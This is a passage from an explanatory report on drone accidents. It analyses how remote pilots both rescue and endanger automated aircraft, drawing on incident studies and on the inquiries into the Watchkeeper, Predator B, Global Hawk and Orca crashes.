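Of the 90 incidents, 60 involved aircraft weighing 2,000 to 15,000 pounds (roughly 900 to 6,800 kg) and 13 involved heavier ones. The other 17 involved aircraft under 400 pounds, which means few, if any, were the small rotorcraft that most civilian pilots fly. The researchers also counted how often the pilots mentioned each of 12 kinds of problem, including link quality, controls and displays, control transfers, data entry slips, weather and outdated lost-link routes. They had asked for rescues as well as errors, but the published slides include no similar list of what the pilots did right.

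The rescues differ in what the human added, and in one the pilot skilfully recovered from a loss of power that people had caused. In *Identification of Human Factors in Unmanned Aviation via Pilot Incident Reports*, an earlier presentation of the study, Hobbs, Cardoza and Null quote a pilot whose team had reassigned the parachute button on a 300-pound aircraft to operate the payload. Nobody realised that the button still cut the engine to idle. When a pilot pressed it during a proficiency check, the aircraft went into a dive, and the pilot restored power and pulled out.

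The aircraft that twice entered its holding pattern in the wrong direction belongs under adaptation, since its pilot had to deal with unexpected behaviour. An aircraft that circles the wrong way could get too close to other traffic, but it isn't about to crash. If the pilot had done nothing, the most likely result was probably a minor problem for air traffic control.

Updating a lost-link route is gap-filling. In the case of the outdated route through terrain, people failed to update it at first, then caught the error at the crew change. The error would have mattered only if the link had dropped before anyone noticed. If the chance of that was, say, one in twenty, catching the error saved an expected one-twentieth of an aircraft.

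Another crew came closer to a crash. They sent an aircraft to a practice area with high ground, where it descended below the height of the surrounding terrain and lost the link. Its lost-link procedure turned it straight towards the mountains. The crew could not intervene until the aircraft passed a gap in the range and the link came back. They then responded well, sending it a better route in case the link failed again.

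Pilots sometimes do their most useful work before an emergency. One pilot was flying about 90 km from the antenna when a mountain peak blocked the signal for about a second, and the aircraft went into its emergency mode. The pilot had programmed the right mode, and said that the aircraft could have been lost with the wrong one. Saving the aircraft took both the pilot's preparation and the automation that carried it out.

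In another case, the people on the ground could do very little. In a longer talk with the same title, Hobbs quotes a pilot whose control station lost mains power after the power company cut a line. The crew lost the link to all of their aircraft. The backup battery could last at most 18 minutes, and it ran out before the generators were running. The quotation stops there. Until the power returned, the aircraft had only their lost-link procedures.

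### Why neither kind of record gives the rescue rate

Accident files omit the flights that pilots saved. In the previous section's invented example, a pilot on the loop supervises automation that fails once in 5,000 flights. Over 100,000 flights, she saves 10 aircraft, fails to save 10 others, and loses 5 that were flying normally. The file records 15 crashes, all with a human in command, and leaves out the 10 aircraft she saved. If the automation failed half as often, a pilot who saved no aircraft and also lost 5 that were flying normally would have the same 15 crashes, so nobody could use the file to tell the two pilots apart.

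Collections of rescues have the opposite bias, because a pilot who takes over when something looks wrong rarely finds out what the aircraft would have done if she had left it alone. If she takes over 200 times, and the automation would have crashed on only 10 of those occasions, she may honestly remember 200 rescues. Her stories then credit her with saving 190 flights that would not have crashed under automation.

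Holbrook and colleagues, in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, illustrate the missing data with a story from the Second World War. Planners mapped the bullet holes on Allied aircraft that had returned and proposed adding armour where there were the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the places with none, because aircraft hit there hadn't come back. Accident investigators have the opposite sample. They study the aircraft that didn't come back and know much less about what protected the rest.

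Safety reporting systems record little about what people do well. Holbrook's team interviewed 12 air traffic controllers, who had 33 years' experience on average. All had filed safety reports, but none had used one to describe in detail something done well. They said that adapting to routine trouble was their job, and that in the present culture they might report a success only if it was extraordinary, such as talking a novice pilot down through cloud. The forms don't encourage such reports either. NASA's system had 14 codes for the type of anomaly and 17 for the primary problem, but only 4 for what a controller did about it.

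### Counting what airline pilots do right

*The Contribution of Pilots to Resilience in Normal Operations* contrasts a few celebrated "heroic saves" with the many more occasions when people contribute to safety through everyday work. Hill's rescue is one of the celebrated saves, whereas Holbrook's team was looking for everyday contributions.

The team asked 21 airline pilots, between flights at an American airport, to describe an unexpected event from routine flying. It then classified their actions as anticipating, monitoring, responding or learning. Pilots described preparing a backup plan and the conditions for using it, listening to other crews on the radio, and delaying a decision until they knew more. One crew that hit a bird announced it on the shared frequency, which didn't help their own flight but gave the aircraft behind them a warning they could use.

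The interviewers didn't ask how often such things happened, so the team also looked for them in flight recordings. They took 500 flights that were too fast when they descended through 1,000 feet and 500 that weren't. They trained a machine-learning model on part of this sample to estimate, at each point of a descent, how likely the flight was to be too fast at 1,000 feet. Then they searched the flights that weren't too fast for moments when the estimate rose and fell again, since a fall might mark something the pilot had done. The estimate dropped on one flight after the selected speed was set lower, and on another after the pilot slowed the descent.

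This method has an advantage over memory because it compares a flight that recovered with similar flights that didn't. However, the pilots avoided excessive speed on an approach, which is far less serious than a crash. The recordings also can't show why a pilot acted, or whether the pilot had created the problem. Holbrook and colleagues warn against calling behaviour good merely because the flight ended well.

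They also cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, which found that only 12.4% kept fully to the published height and route on arrival. Some of the deviations may have been necessary, for example to avoid storms. A designer who built an autopilot from the published procedures alone would be automating something that most flights don't do.

BALPA cites a NASA estimate from this research that pilots intervene about 157,000 times to keep flights safe for every pilot error that contributes to an accident. NASA's team gives the figures behind the estimate in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article for ALPA, the North American pilots' union. There is one accident per 629,000 flights, and 20% of flights have malfunctions that need the crew's attention. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there is one such accident per 786,000 flights or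 so, and a fifth of those flights, about 157,000, have such malfunctions.

That figure counts interventions, and nobody knows how many of them prevented a crash. Many malfunctions are minor. But as BALPA notes, the figure leaves out storms, traffic and everything else crews deal with besides malfunctions. To break even, pilots would need to have prevented one accident in 157,000 interventions. They almost certainly do better than that in today's airliners, which are designed to be flown by a crew. An airliner designed to fly without one would handle many of those malfunctions itself, and the estimate can't show how such an airliner would compare.

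Researchers may get a better answer from simulators, because they can repeat the same failure and vary what the human does. Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* describes a team from NASA and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University that has used captioned video of simulator sessions to identify good performance by pilots.

### What carries over to remote pilots

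Planning ahead probably carries over best from airline flying to remote piloting. An airline crew that prepares a second plan and decides what would trigger it does much the same as a remote pilot who keeps the lost-link route current. The remote pilot needs this habit more, because the aircraft may have to carry out the plan without her.

Monitoring carries over less well to remote pilots. Holbrook's airline pilots described noticing that the controls felt different from normal, which a remote pilot cannot do. They also listened to other crews on the radio. A remote pilot can often do the same, but usually through the control link, with a delay and only while the link works. The external pilot at Lydd could see and hear the aircraft because he was standing at the airfield. His colleagues indoors relied on instruments and noticed the problem later than he did.

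The figure of 157,000 doesn't apply to unmanned aircraft. They tend to break more often than airliners, so their pilots have more flights to save, but delay and missing information make each one harder to save. Without data, there is no way to tell which effect is larger. Hobbs and Null list the positive contribution of humans to highly automated, remotely operated systems among the topics that need more study.

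Unmanned aircraft could make saves easier to count, because every command from a remote pilot passes through equipment that can record it. An operator could find each takeover in the logs, then simulate the flight from that moment with nobody at the controls. That would require better records than those from Lydd, where the aircraft stored only every fifth value that its autopilot received from the external pilot's link, and the control station didn't record its alarms. The AAIB had only the crew's word on whether any alarms had gone off.

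## The British Army's Watchkeeper losses, 2014 to 2018

When a British Army Watchkeeper crashed at Boscombe Down in November 2015, investigators had flight data, logs from the ground computer and recordings of the crew's voices during the landing, which were much better records than the AAIB had from Lydd. Watchkeeper is a surveillance aircraft that takes off, flies and lands automatically while a crew supervises. BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* reports five crashes by the summer of 2018, out of a fleet of 54. Boscombe Down is in Wiltshire, although the article places all five crashes in mid Wales. All five involved faults in the automation or its sensors, but in the last one the aircraft was flying itself to safety when the pilot cut the engine.

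### What the crew can command

A Watchkeeper is 6.5 metres long, with a wingspan of about 11 metres and a rear propeller, and weighs up to 500 kg. The crew work in a 20-foot container on the ground. The pilot looks after the flight, a payload operator works the cameras and radar, and the captain sits behind them. None of them has a control stick. According to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017), the operators select waypoints on a map and the aircraft flies itself to them.

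The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the report on the Boscombe Down crash, describes how the aircraft lands. The pilot commands the landing, and the aircraft flies to the last waypoint of its route, the "connect point", where it starts down a three-degree slope to the runway. Throughout the descent, its flight computer checks position, speed, height and the health of its own equipment. If something is out of limits, the computer abandons the landing and the aircraft goes around, climbing away and getting into position for another try. The inquiry lists 20 conditions that cause an automatic abort. The crew can also order one with a key.

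For 12 of the 20 conditions, the crew can set an override before the landing, and the aircraft will then continue even if that condition occurs. A master override disables every automatic abort and leaves only the crew's own abort key working. The guidance recommends it when going around might endanger lives more than landing would. A separate key cuts the engine.

The crew are on the loop for the landing. They can abort it, and they can stop the computer from aborting it, but they cannot fly the aircraft themselves. If they dislike what it is doing close to the ground, they can only order a go-around, cut the engine or let it continue.

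### How the software detects a landing

After touchdown, a Watchkeeper moves its tail surfaces to push the nose down, which presses the nose wheel onto the runway so that the aircraft can steer. If it does this in the air, it dives. The software therefore has to detect whether the aircraft has landed.

The Hermes 450, on which Watchkeeper is based, had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear to detect touchdown. Some of the switches failed, and the Army wanted Watchkeeper to use rough strips, where more of them would break. Thales, the main contractor, chose to have software infer touchdown instead. Watchkeeper has a switch on its nose gear, but only to keep the radar and a high-powered laser from operating on the ground. The flight computer doesn't use it to detect a landing.

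When two laser altimeters under the fuselage show a height of less than a metre, the software starts checking for a touchdown, which it detects from a jolt as the main wheels hit and a drop of the nose as the nose wheel comes down. It subtracts the pitch rate, in degrees per second, from a measure of vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, and registers a touchdown if the result stays above 7 for a tenth of a second. A falling nose has a negative pitch rate, so a nose that drops faster than seven degrees per second for that long is enough without any jolt.

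If the aircraft seems to bounce, the software waits for the bounce to end before it registers "on ground". The computer aborts the landing if the landing roll hasn't begun within 2.8 seconds of the first low laser reading.

The first step is unreliable in dense cloud, which reflects the laser light and can make the altimeters show less than a metre when the aircraft is hundreds of feet up. The altimeters switch on at the connect point, where the aircraft also begins its descent and its nose may be dropping.

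### WK031 and WK006

The first aircraft to crash was WK031, on a flight from West Wales Airport near Aberporth on 16 October 2014. Its civilian crew included two experienced former RAF pilots, according to UAS Vision. The weather was getting worse, and the crew evidently overrode the automatic aborts, since Thales later gave a presentation called "WK031 Incident Use of Master Override". International Business Times' *Oops! Multi-million pound UK Army surveillance drone crashed due to computer glitch* says that they overrode the automatic landing, but that can't be quite right, because they had no means of landing the aircraft by hand.

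The software then registered a landing too early. FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up when it pitched nose down into the ground. The crew had received no alert, believed that everything was in order, and had about a second to react. They could have saved the aircraft only by leaving the override off beforehand. To see why that mattered, they would have needed to know that one of the aborts they were cancelling also protected the aircraft from a false touchdown. It is doubtful that any crew could have known this before the first such accident.

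The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, issued safety advice in February 2015, and the Army resumed Watchkeeper flights in March. On 2 November the Army lost WK006 in much the same way.

Fog covered Boscombe Down all that day. The captain thought it was a good opportunity to show two newly qualified operators how the radar worked through cloud, and to build their confidence in the system. When they brought the aircraft back, visibility was about 200 metres and the cloud base was below 100 feet. The ground radar that guides landings had failed, so the aircraft had to use GPS. Before the first approach, the crew set an override that their reference cards prescribed for cloud. It suppressed the ground-proximity abort, which false laser height readings would trigger.

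At the connect point, the lasers showed less than a metre. The timer ran out and the aircraft went around. The crew saw "Land Status Timeout" and pressed "land" again, expecting the aircraft to rejoin the approach. Instead, it turned towards the start of the landing route, and they had to abort by hand. On the second approach, the software registered a touchdown and a bounce while the aircraft was still in the air, and then the timer ran out again.

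None of the single overrides covers the timer. The crew discussed this with the authorising officer, who was with them in the control station, and selected the master override.

On the third approach, the aircraft was 362 feet up when its laser altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres. Within four seconds, the software had registered a touchdown, a bounce and then "on ground". The timer ran out as before, but this time the computer ignored it. The aircraft flew a normal approach for most of a minute. About 22 seconds before the crash, the computer rejected its laser heights as wrong and stopped using both altimeters, but it kept the "on ground" status that it had inferred from them. At seven metres, when it should have started to level off, the aircraft went straight to the actions that follow a landing and hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down.

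A better-informed crew could have saved WK006. On the second and third approaches, their screens briefly showed "Air Jump". The investigators concluded that this meant the software had registered a touchdown, but the aircraft was still over 300 feet up. A pilot who understood the message on the third approach would have had almost a minute to press the abort key, which still worked, and any abort resets the software to "in air".

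They would still have had to land the aircraft somewhere. It could have stayed up for about another seven hours, based on the inquiry's figures for fuel load and consumption, but thicker fog was forecast for the early evening.

The crew was competent by the usual measures. The captain was an instructor with 92 hours of real Watchkeeper flying and 141 in simulators. The authorising officer had 435 real hours. The pilot had 48 and was on his first flight since finishing the conversion course. Supervision was weaker, and the Defence Safety Authority (2016) recommended that the unit's flying supervisors be qualified on Watchkeeper and in current practice before taking up the post.

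It is hard to say whether to attribute the loss of WK006 to the automation or the crew. The aircraft's height reading was wrong, but abandoning the first two landings was still correct. Without a crew to select an override, the aircraft would probably have kept going around until the cloud cleared or the fuel ran out.

### Two aircraft in Cardigan Bay

In 2017 the programme lost two aircraft in under two months, both over the sea near Aberporth.

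WK042 was on a trial of ice-detection equipment on 3 February. Cambrian News reports that moisture built up in one of its pitot sensors, the automated flight systems malfunctioned as a result, and the aircraft stalled. A pitot sensor is a forward-facing tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air, which the computer uses to calculate airspeed. Watchkeeper's computer adjusts the throttle to hold a chosen speed. If a wet sensor reads too high, the computer slows the aircraft until the wings no longer produce enough lift. The software also has protections to keep the aircraft within safe limits, but its protection against flying too slowly depends on an accurate airspeed reading. Watchkeeper has two pitot systems, but the second didn't prevent the crash.

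The airspeed shown to the crew presumably came from the same pressures. An alert crew might have noticed that, after allowing for wind, it disagreed with the GPS ground speed. A pilot on board an aeroplane who distrusts the airspeed can set a known power and hold a known nose angle until the readings make sense again. A Watchkeeper pilot can't do this because the crew have no command for nose angle. A better-informed crew might have turned back early to leave the damp air, but once the aircraft had stalled, knowing more would probably not have helped them.

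WK043 took off in fair weather at 10:36 on 24 March, flown by Royal Artillery pilots under instruction from contractors. According to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*, the engine speed began to fluctuate soon after take-off and a series of error messages followed. The crew steered the aircraft out to sea, and it crashed into the bay about 20 minutes into the flight. The official inquiry found that a computer failure caused the crash and that inadequate training contributed. Janes reported that a back-up in the flight-control system had also failed.

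Since the investigators listed training, they evidently thought that a better-prepared crew would have had a better chance, though how much better is unclear. A crew who understood the messages might have tried to land at once, but they would have had to rely on the faulty flight controls. Heading out to sea kept the aircraft away from people, but the formula for lost aircraft does not count that in the crew's favour.

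### The engine cut on WK050

On 13 June 2018, WK050 came in to land at West Wales Airport. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018), a database entry that users can edit, lists the 47th Regiment Royal Artillery as the operator.

The Ministry of Defence (2019) released a redacted version of the inquiry's report in response to a Freedom of Information request, and BBC News quotes its main findings. The aircraft touched down beyond its planned point and veered to the right. The flight computer failed to register the landing, so it aborted the landing as the aircraft neared the end of the runway. The engine powered up and the aircraft climbed away. At about 40 feet (12 metres), the pilot pressed the engine-cut key. WK050 glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point, less than a mile from a school that was holding its sports day. Nobody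 was hurt.

The report concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". It also said that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed the go-around, and they could have ordered another approach.

Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* gives nearly the opposite version, in which the aircraft would have completed its go-around had the crew "taken control". This must be a mistake, since the BBC quotes the report and Forces News paraphrases it. The crew did intervene, which is why the aircraft crashed, and an automatic go-around doesn't need anyone to take control.

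WK050's software failed to register that the aircraft had landed, the reverse of the error on WK031 and WK006, whose computers registered a landing while they were still in the air. Going around is the right response when an aircraft is running out of runway and hasn't landed, and it was also a good option for WK050 after touchdown. The aircraft had a working engine and was climbing. The manoeuvre was not unusual, since WK006 had twice climbed away safely from abandoned landings before its last approach.

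The BBC's account doesn't give the pilot's reasons, so what follows is a guess at how the flight might have looked from the control station. The pilot was expecting a landing. The aircraft was long and off to the right, and then its engine speed rose when it should have been at idle. If the aircraft had still been on the runway and about to run off the end, cutting the engine would have been sensible. But it was 12 metres up and climbing, and cutting the engine removed the thrust that kept it in the air. The pilot may have had a few seconds to tell the difference. In the 2015 description of the system, the crew learn the reason for an automatic abort only after the computer has begun it.

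Like the external pilot at Lydd, WK050's crew had an aircraft with no engine power near a runway, but after the engine cut they did not have his several hundred feet of height or his ability to steer.

Of the five crashes, this is the clearest case of a human overriding a machine that was doing the right thing, so it counts towards the harmful intervention rate. Calculating that rate would also require the number of flights. Without the intervention, WK050 might still have failed to land safely, because whatever had stopped the computer from registering the first landing might have done so again, but the crew would have had time to think while the aircraft was in the air.

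On WK050 an automation fault led to the pilot's harmful intervention, but the formula treats automation failures and harmful interventions as separate quantities. If the aircraft had landed and rolled to a stop, the pilot would have had no reason to touch the key. Harmful interventions are probably concentrated on flights where the automation does something surprising but safe. If so, automation that surprises its crews less often will reduce both kinds of loss, although crews will have less practice at dealing with the surprises that remain.

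### Too much for the crew to know

When the inquiries into the two 2017 crashes came out, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the ministry. Janes quotes him as saying that they had not fully understood how Watchkeeper works and had given "a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper". The inquiries recommended more than 50 changes.

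WK006 illustrates this complexity. To understand the message "Land Status Timeout" at 300 feet, the pilot had to know that the laser altimeters switch on at the connect point, that cloud can reflect their beams, that a low reading makes the software check for a touchdown, and that the software allows 2.8 seconds for the landing roll to begin. He never operated any of these systems himself. A message giving the height as 1 metre by laser and 110 metres by GPS would have been much more informative, and he could have understood it with hardly any training.

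Two of the overrides had their names swapped, so a pilot who wanted to suppress false ground-proximity aborts had to select the one called "altitude deviation". The Defence Safety Authority calls this a known problem, and the crews had a document of known problems and workarounds. Errors in the training material and safety-critical deficiencies in the manuals had contributed to delays earlier in the programme.

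A Watchkeeper crew's competence therefore depended partly on the aircraft. The captain, with the same 92 hours, would have been more competent with a screen that showed the conflicting heights. Training can't make up for a design that the people responsible for it don't fully understand, because the training can't cover what they don't know. Even the WK006 investigators had to learn the landing logic from a specification owned by the manufacturer, Elbit Systems, which they could read only under the companies' supervision.

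This weakens any argument from these crashes for giving humans less to do in flying such aircraft. If a pilot presses the wrong key because the system has misled him, a better display may prevent the next crash as effectively as removing the pilot. It also weakens the opposite argument, because a human in command is a reasonable safeguard only if the design allows that person to be competent, and a programme can take years to find out whether it does.

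### Limits on what the crew can order

Another remedy is to check the crew's commands before the aircraft carries them out. Watchkeeper already does some of this. The ground computer checks that each flight command clears terrain, stays within airspace limits and leaves the aircraft able to glide to an emergency landing place. The flight computer on board accepts only valid commands. These checks work well enough for a badly placed waypoint, but they didn't stop the engine cut on WK050.

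A stricter rule that blocked engine cuts while the aircraft was in the air and climbing normally would have saved WK050. But if the pilot had pressed the key a few seconds earlier, with the aircraft still on the runway, cutting the engine might have been the best thing to do, and would probably have done less damage than crashing into a tree. Because the computer had not registered the landing, a rule that relied on its record of whether the aircraft was airborne would have blocked that command too.

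The rule would need separate evidence, such as the nose-gear switch that the landing software ignores. It would also need an exception for a healthy aircraft climbing towards people or other traffic, because deliberately crashing it may be the least bad choice. Each exception makes the system harder for its crew to understand, which was Felton's original complaint.

A milder option is to require the pilot to confirm an engine cut in flight. The flight termination guideline that Hobbs helped to write calls for two distinct actions, and an engine cut could require the same. The pilot would still make the decision, with a delay of a second or two. This helps prevent accidental engine cuts, but it helps much less when the pilot is sure that the aircraft is out of control, because he will confirm the command.

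Limiting the master override would involve a similar trade-off. The computer could be programmed not to register a touchdown, whatever the crew had selected, while GPS showed the aircraft hundreds of feet up. That would have saved WK006 with almost no drawback. Removing the override altogether would also have saved it, or at least sent it around a third time. But without the override, an aircraft that was nearly out of fuel would crash if a faulty sensor kept aborting its landings, even when the crew could see that the approach was good.

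In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, a pilot on the loop watches automation that fails once in 5,000 flights. In every 100,000 flights, she saves 10 aircraft and loses 5 that would have been fine. A limit that blocks 80% of her harmful commands saves 4 of those 5, so it is worth having as long as it blocks fewer than 40% of her rescues. If the automation fails once in 500 flights, she makes 100 rescues per 100,000 flights, and the limit does more harm than good once it blocks more than 4% of them. If the automation fails only once in 100,000 flights, she makes one rescue in every 200,000 flights, and the limit would be worth having even if it blocked them all.

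## Three crashes traced to the pilot's controls

The pilot who cut WK050's engine pressed the key deliberately. In April 2006, the pilot of a Predator B flying over Arizona unknowingly shut off its fuel by switching to a backup console with a lever in the wrong position. Such levers exist to let a person intervene, so the losses they cause count towards the harmful intervention rate.

### A lever with two jobs

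The Predator B is a turboprop aircraft with a 20-metre wingspan and a maximum weight of about 4,500 kg. US Customs and Border Protection owned this one and used it to patrol the Mexican border. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots. The *Brief of Accident* (2007) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the flight from recorded data and interviews.

The control station, at an army airfield in Sierra Vista, had two almost identical consoles. The pilot flew from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other, which could also be used to fly the aircraft as a backup. Both had a "condition lever". On the console being used to fly, pushing the lever forward kept the fuel valve open, the middle position closed the valve, and pulling the lever back turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the console being used for the camera,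 the same lever adjusted the camera's iris. The middle position locked the iris, so the lever was usually left there.

The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m. Shortly afterwards, one of his screens went blank, then came back with frozen data. He told the agent that he needed the camera console, and the agent left the control station. The pilot didn't consult the five-item checklist for switching consoles, and later said he had been in a hurry. He checked the first two items, that the stability system was on and that the ignition was "hot", but not the third, which was to match the position of the condition lever.

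When control passed to the camera console at 03:32:57, the console's lever was in the middle position, so the fuel valve closed. Four seconds later, an engine-out warning appeared on a lower display. The warning tone was the same for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had dropped. The main display showed no engine data because a camera operator doesn't need any. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why, and he told the technician that this console had locked up as well.

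The technician advised him to send the aircraft into its lost-link procedure, and switched off the ground transmitter to trigger it. The engine had stopped, so the aircraft could only glide down until the ground blocked the radio signal.

The recorded data end 126 seconds after the transfer. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, reports that the camera console was not locked up and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure. He probably needed only to push the lever forward, since the engine normally restarted itself in the air with the lever there.

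While deciding what to do, the pilot had telephoned his former instructor, who was in a building across the tarmac. The instructor arrived just after the transmitter shut off, looked at the console and said the controls were in the wrong positions, but it was too late to restore contact. To save battery power, the aircraft had switched off the transponder that reported its height to air traffic control, so controllers did not know how high it was when it glided out of its reserved airspace. It hit the ground near Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

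### What went wrong before the lever

The pilot skipped the checklist. The NTSB named this as a probable cause, along with the absence of an instructor from the control station. The border agency had approved the pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. An official who was still in training had given that approval verbally, which was unusual.

Better training might well have prevented this crash. The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no condition lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. His training form listed handovers in the air among the exercises he hadn't done. A pilot who had practised handovers a few times would have been more likely to move the lever, or at least to suspect it when the aircraft began to sink.

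The design made the error easy to commit and hard to notice, and the problem was already known. In July 2004, the crew of a very similar aircraft, operated by the US Coast Guard, switched positions and cut off the fuel. The engine stopped, but the crew restarted it. A change proposed after the Nogales crash was meant to block any transfer between consoles while their levers were in different positions, but the agency and the manufacturer had not yet given the NTSB the details when it wrote its letter.

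The frozen console was a separate fault, and nobody found its cause. A log in the control station recorded 16 lockups since December 2005. The aircraft had made only 118 flights in total, so there was at least one lockup for every seven or eight flights. Two occurred on the ground just before the last flight. Technicians got the consoles working by swapping their main processor cards, but the NTSB pointed out that this may have moved the fault to the backup. If pilots have to switch to a backup console that often, switching is a normal part of flying, and each switch gives them another chance to leave the lever in the middle.

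The aircraft was working properly until the fuel valve closed. If the pilot had switched off the transmitter before changing consoles, the aircraft would probably have flown its lost-link route under power, giving him time to set up the camera console or the nearby mobile control station, which was already running. Other traffic would still have been in some danger, because the pilot who prepared the mission had stored a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, below the reserved airspace, which began at 14,000 feet.

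The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists the agency's 22 recommendations. Some would give people a larger role, such as having a backup pilot or an equivalent person readily available. Others would make the aircraft less dependent on people. The NTSB wanted a way to restart the engine without direct radio contact during a lost-link flight, possibly by having the aircraft do it by itself, and a lost-link route that ended in a safe place to crash. It also asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to make operators report every safety-related incident or malfunction within 30 days. Such reports would help to estimate the harmful intervention rate.

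### Two crews and one Global Hawk

Marchbank's account of the Global Hawk crash near Grand Forks ends with the pilot who left a frozen workstation connected to the aircraft. The pilot eventually cut the link, and Air Force investigators put most of the blame on two other people.

One ground station controls a Global Hawk for most of its mission, and another, the launch and recovery element, handles take-off and landing. According to Air Combat Command's summary of the investigation, *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the mission workstation locked up at about 06:16 on 6 August 2021, and the aircraft started for home on a stored route. The mission pilot was supposed to cut the link promptly so that the aircraft would also descend, but didn't, and it stayed high.

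According to a press article about the investigation, reposted by the forum user daftandbarmy in *USAF pins RQ-4B loss on crew error, control logic ignorance*, the aircraft was at 54,000 feet when the workstation froze. It was 19,000 feet higher than originally planned because of an earlier command to override its altitude. That command presumably stayed in force for as long as the link lasted.

The aircraft was still too high when it reached the approach, so its program selected a go-around. The mission pilot cut the link only as the aircraft passed the final approach fix, where the last part of the approach begins. Soon afterwards, a pilot at the launch and recovery station, supervised by an instructor, connected to the aircraft.

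This landing pilot took too long to configure the workstation, and then sent the aircraft an altitude override instead of a new route. As a result, the aircraft was about 4,000 feet too high when it next reached the final approach fix. On an ordinary three-degree slope, an aircraft needs more than 12 nautical miles to lose that much height. Neither the pilot nor the instructor noticed the extra height, and neither knew that the aircraft would try to land after crossing the fix a second time unless somebody sent it a new route. It overshot the base and hit a farm field 6.8 miles north of the runway, 71 minutes after the lockup.

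The investigators found that the landing pilot's wrong command and the instructor's failure to step in caused the crash, and that the mission pilot's delay and the frozen workstation contributed significantly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* reports that the workstation froze at about the time the mission pilot asked for several detailed status reports within a minute. The investigators could not say for certain that the requests caused the freeze. No documented procedure covered making so many requests, so it would be unfair to count them as the mission pilot's error.

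Some of the fault lies in the aircraft's programming. Watchkeeper's computer can abandon repeated landing attempts, but the Global Hawk's stored route had no further go-around after the one it had already made. The reposted article says the manufacturer designed it that way. An aircraft programmed not to start an approach from 4,000 feet too high would have survived the wrong command if it had another route to follow.

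More training might not have saved this aircraft, even though the crew's main problem was that they didn't know a rule. Carraway's Global Hawk training unit had already spent more time on the aircraft's logic than on landings, and one of the two people at the landing workstation was an instructor. CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, comments in *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation (Abridged)* that the crew fell further and further behind the aircraft as it ran through its program. CHIRP concludes that civilian pilots who fly beyond visual range will need a very high standard of training in such logic. One could equally conclude that a landing shouldn't depend on a rule that an Air Force instructor doesn't know. An on-screen message that the next approach would be the last might have helped more than extra training.

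If nobody had reconnected to the aircraft, it would probably have come round at about the right height and landed by itself, although the investigators' published summary doesn't say so. It was on its go-around route, its link to the frozen workstation was gone, and the landing pilot's override was what left it 4,000 feet too high. If that inference is right, people twice kept a working aircraft from landing.

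### A switch at the hospital

A delivery drone crashed near Coventry on 25 March 2025 because of a handheld controller like the one at Lydd. CHIRP's *AAIB Bulletin* (2025) reproduces much of the British investigators' report. The aircraft, a Phoenix Wings Orca, weighed 38.9 kg, took off vertically and then flew on its wings. Its operator was rehearsing for a demonstration by flying it back and forth between a farm and a field beside Coventry Hospital.

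The remote pilot controlled the flight from a computer several miles away. At the farm, a pad manager had a handheld controller for take-offs and landings. A safety pilot at the hospital had another, which he or she could use to take manual control, arm or disarm the aircraft, and end the flight in an emergency. The remote pilot and the safety pilot each had to set their controls to "disarm" after a landing and back to "arm" before the next take-off, coordinating by two-way radio.

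They completed five flights in about an hour. When the aircraft left the farm on the sixth, the safety pilot's switch was still set to "disarm". This made no difference at first, because the controller was out of range. About halfway to the hospital, the aircraft came within range and its motors stopped. It held its height for a moment, then stalled and fell from 60 metres. The "disarm" setting had also disabled its emergency parachute. It came down in a wood open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre, and nobody was hurt.

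The AAIB attributes the crash to a software bug combined with the mismatch between the two pilots' settings. This was a lighter investigation than the one at Lydd, based on an accident report form that the pilot submitted. However, recorded data support the main point by showing that the controller was set to "disarm" when it connected. The safety pilot said he had not moved the switch during the flight. The AAIB thinks he had most likely set it correctly to "disarm" after the previous landing and it had stayed there.

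The human error was failing to move a switch. The checklist didn't require the two pilots to confirm the setting with each other, and the AAIB thought several flights in quick succession might have made a mismatch easier to miss. CHIRP recommends a spoken check between the pilots and regular practice in handing over between controllers. Both seem sensible, and the spoken check might well have saved this aircraft. But a crew that repeats the same check ten times a day will eventually get it wrong, and that mistake shouldn't make the aircraft crash. CHIRP also says the manufacturer's quality control should have caught software that could disable the parachute at the same time as the motors.

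Unlike the false command at Lydd, this command matched the controller's real setting, and the aircraft followed it. Both aircraft had been flying normally until they came within range of the controller held by the person who was there to step in if something went wrong. But the Orca's motors stopped at only 60 metres, so nobody had time to react.

### Three ways to hand over control

Unlike an airline crew, remote pilots can hand over a flight to someone outside the aircraft, and they routinely do so between consoles, between ground stations and sometimes between continents. Hobbs told Marchbank that the outgoing pilot may then go home, so the person who knows most about the flight so far is no longer in the room.

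Hobbs describes three ways to transfer control between stations. In a seamless transfer, control switches instantly. In an overlapping transfer ("make before you break"), both stations can command the aircraft for a while, so the pilots have to avoid sending commands at the same time. In a transfer with a gap ("break before you make"), the outgoing station disconnects before the incoming one connects. For several seconds or longer, nobody can command the aircraft or speak to air traffic control through its radio. Some unmanned aircraft used this method when Hobbs was writing, but the FAA had said in 2013 that it would not accept the method for future operations in civil airspace.

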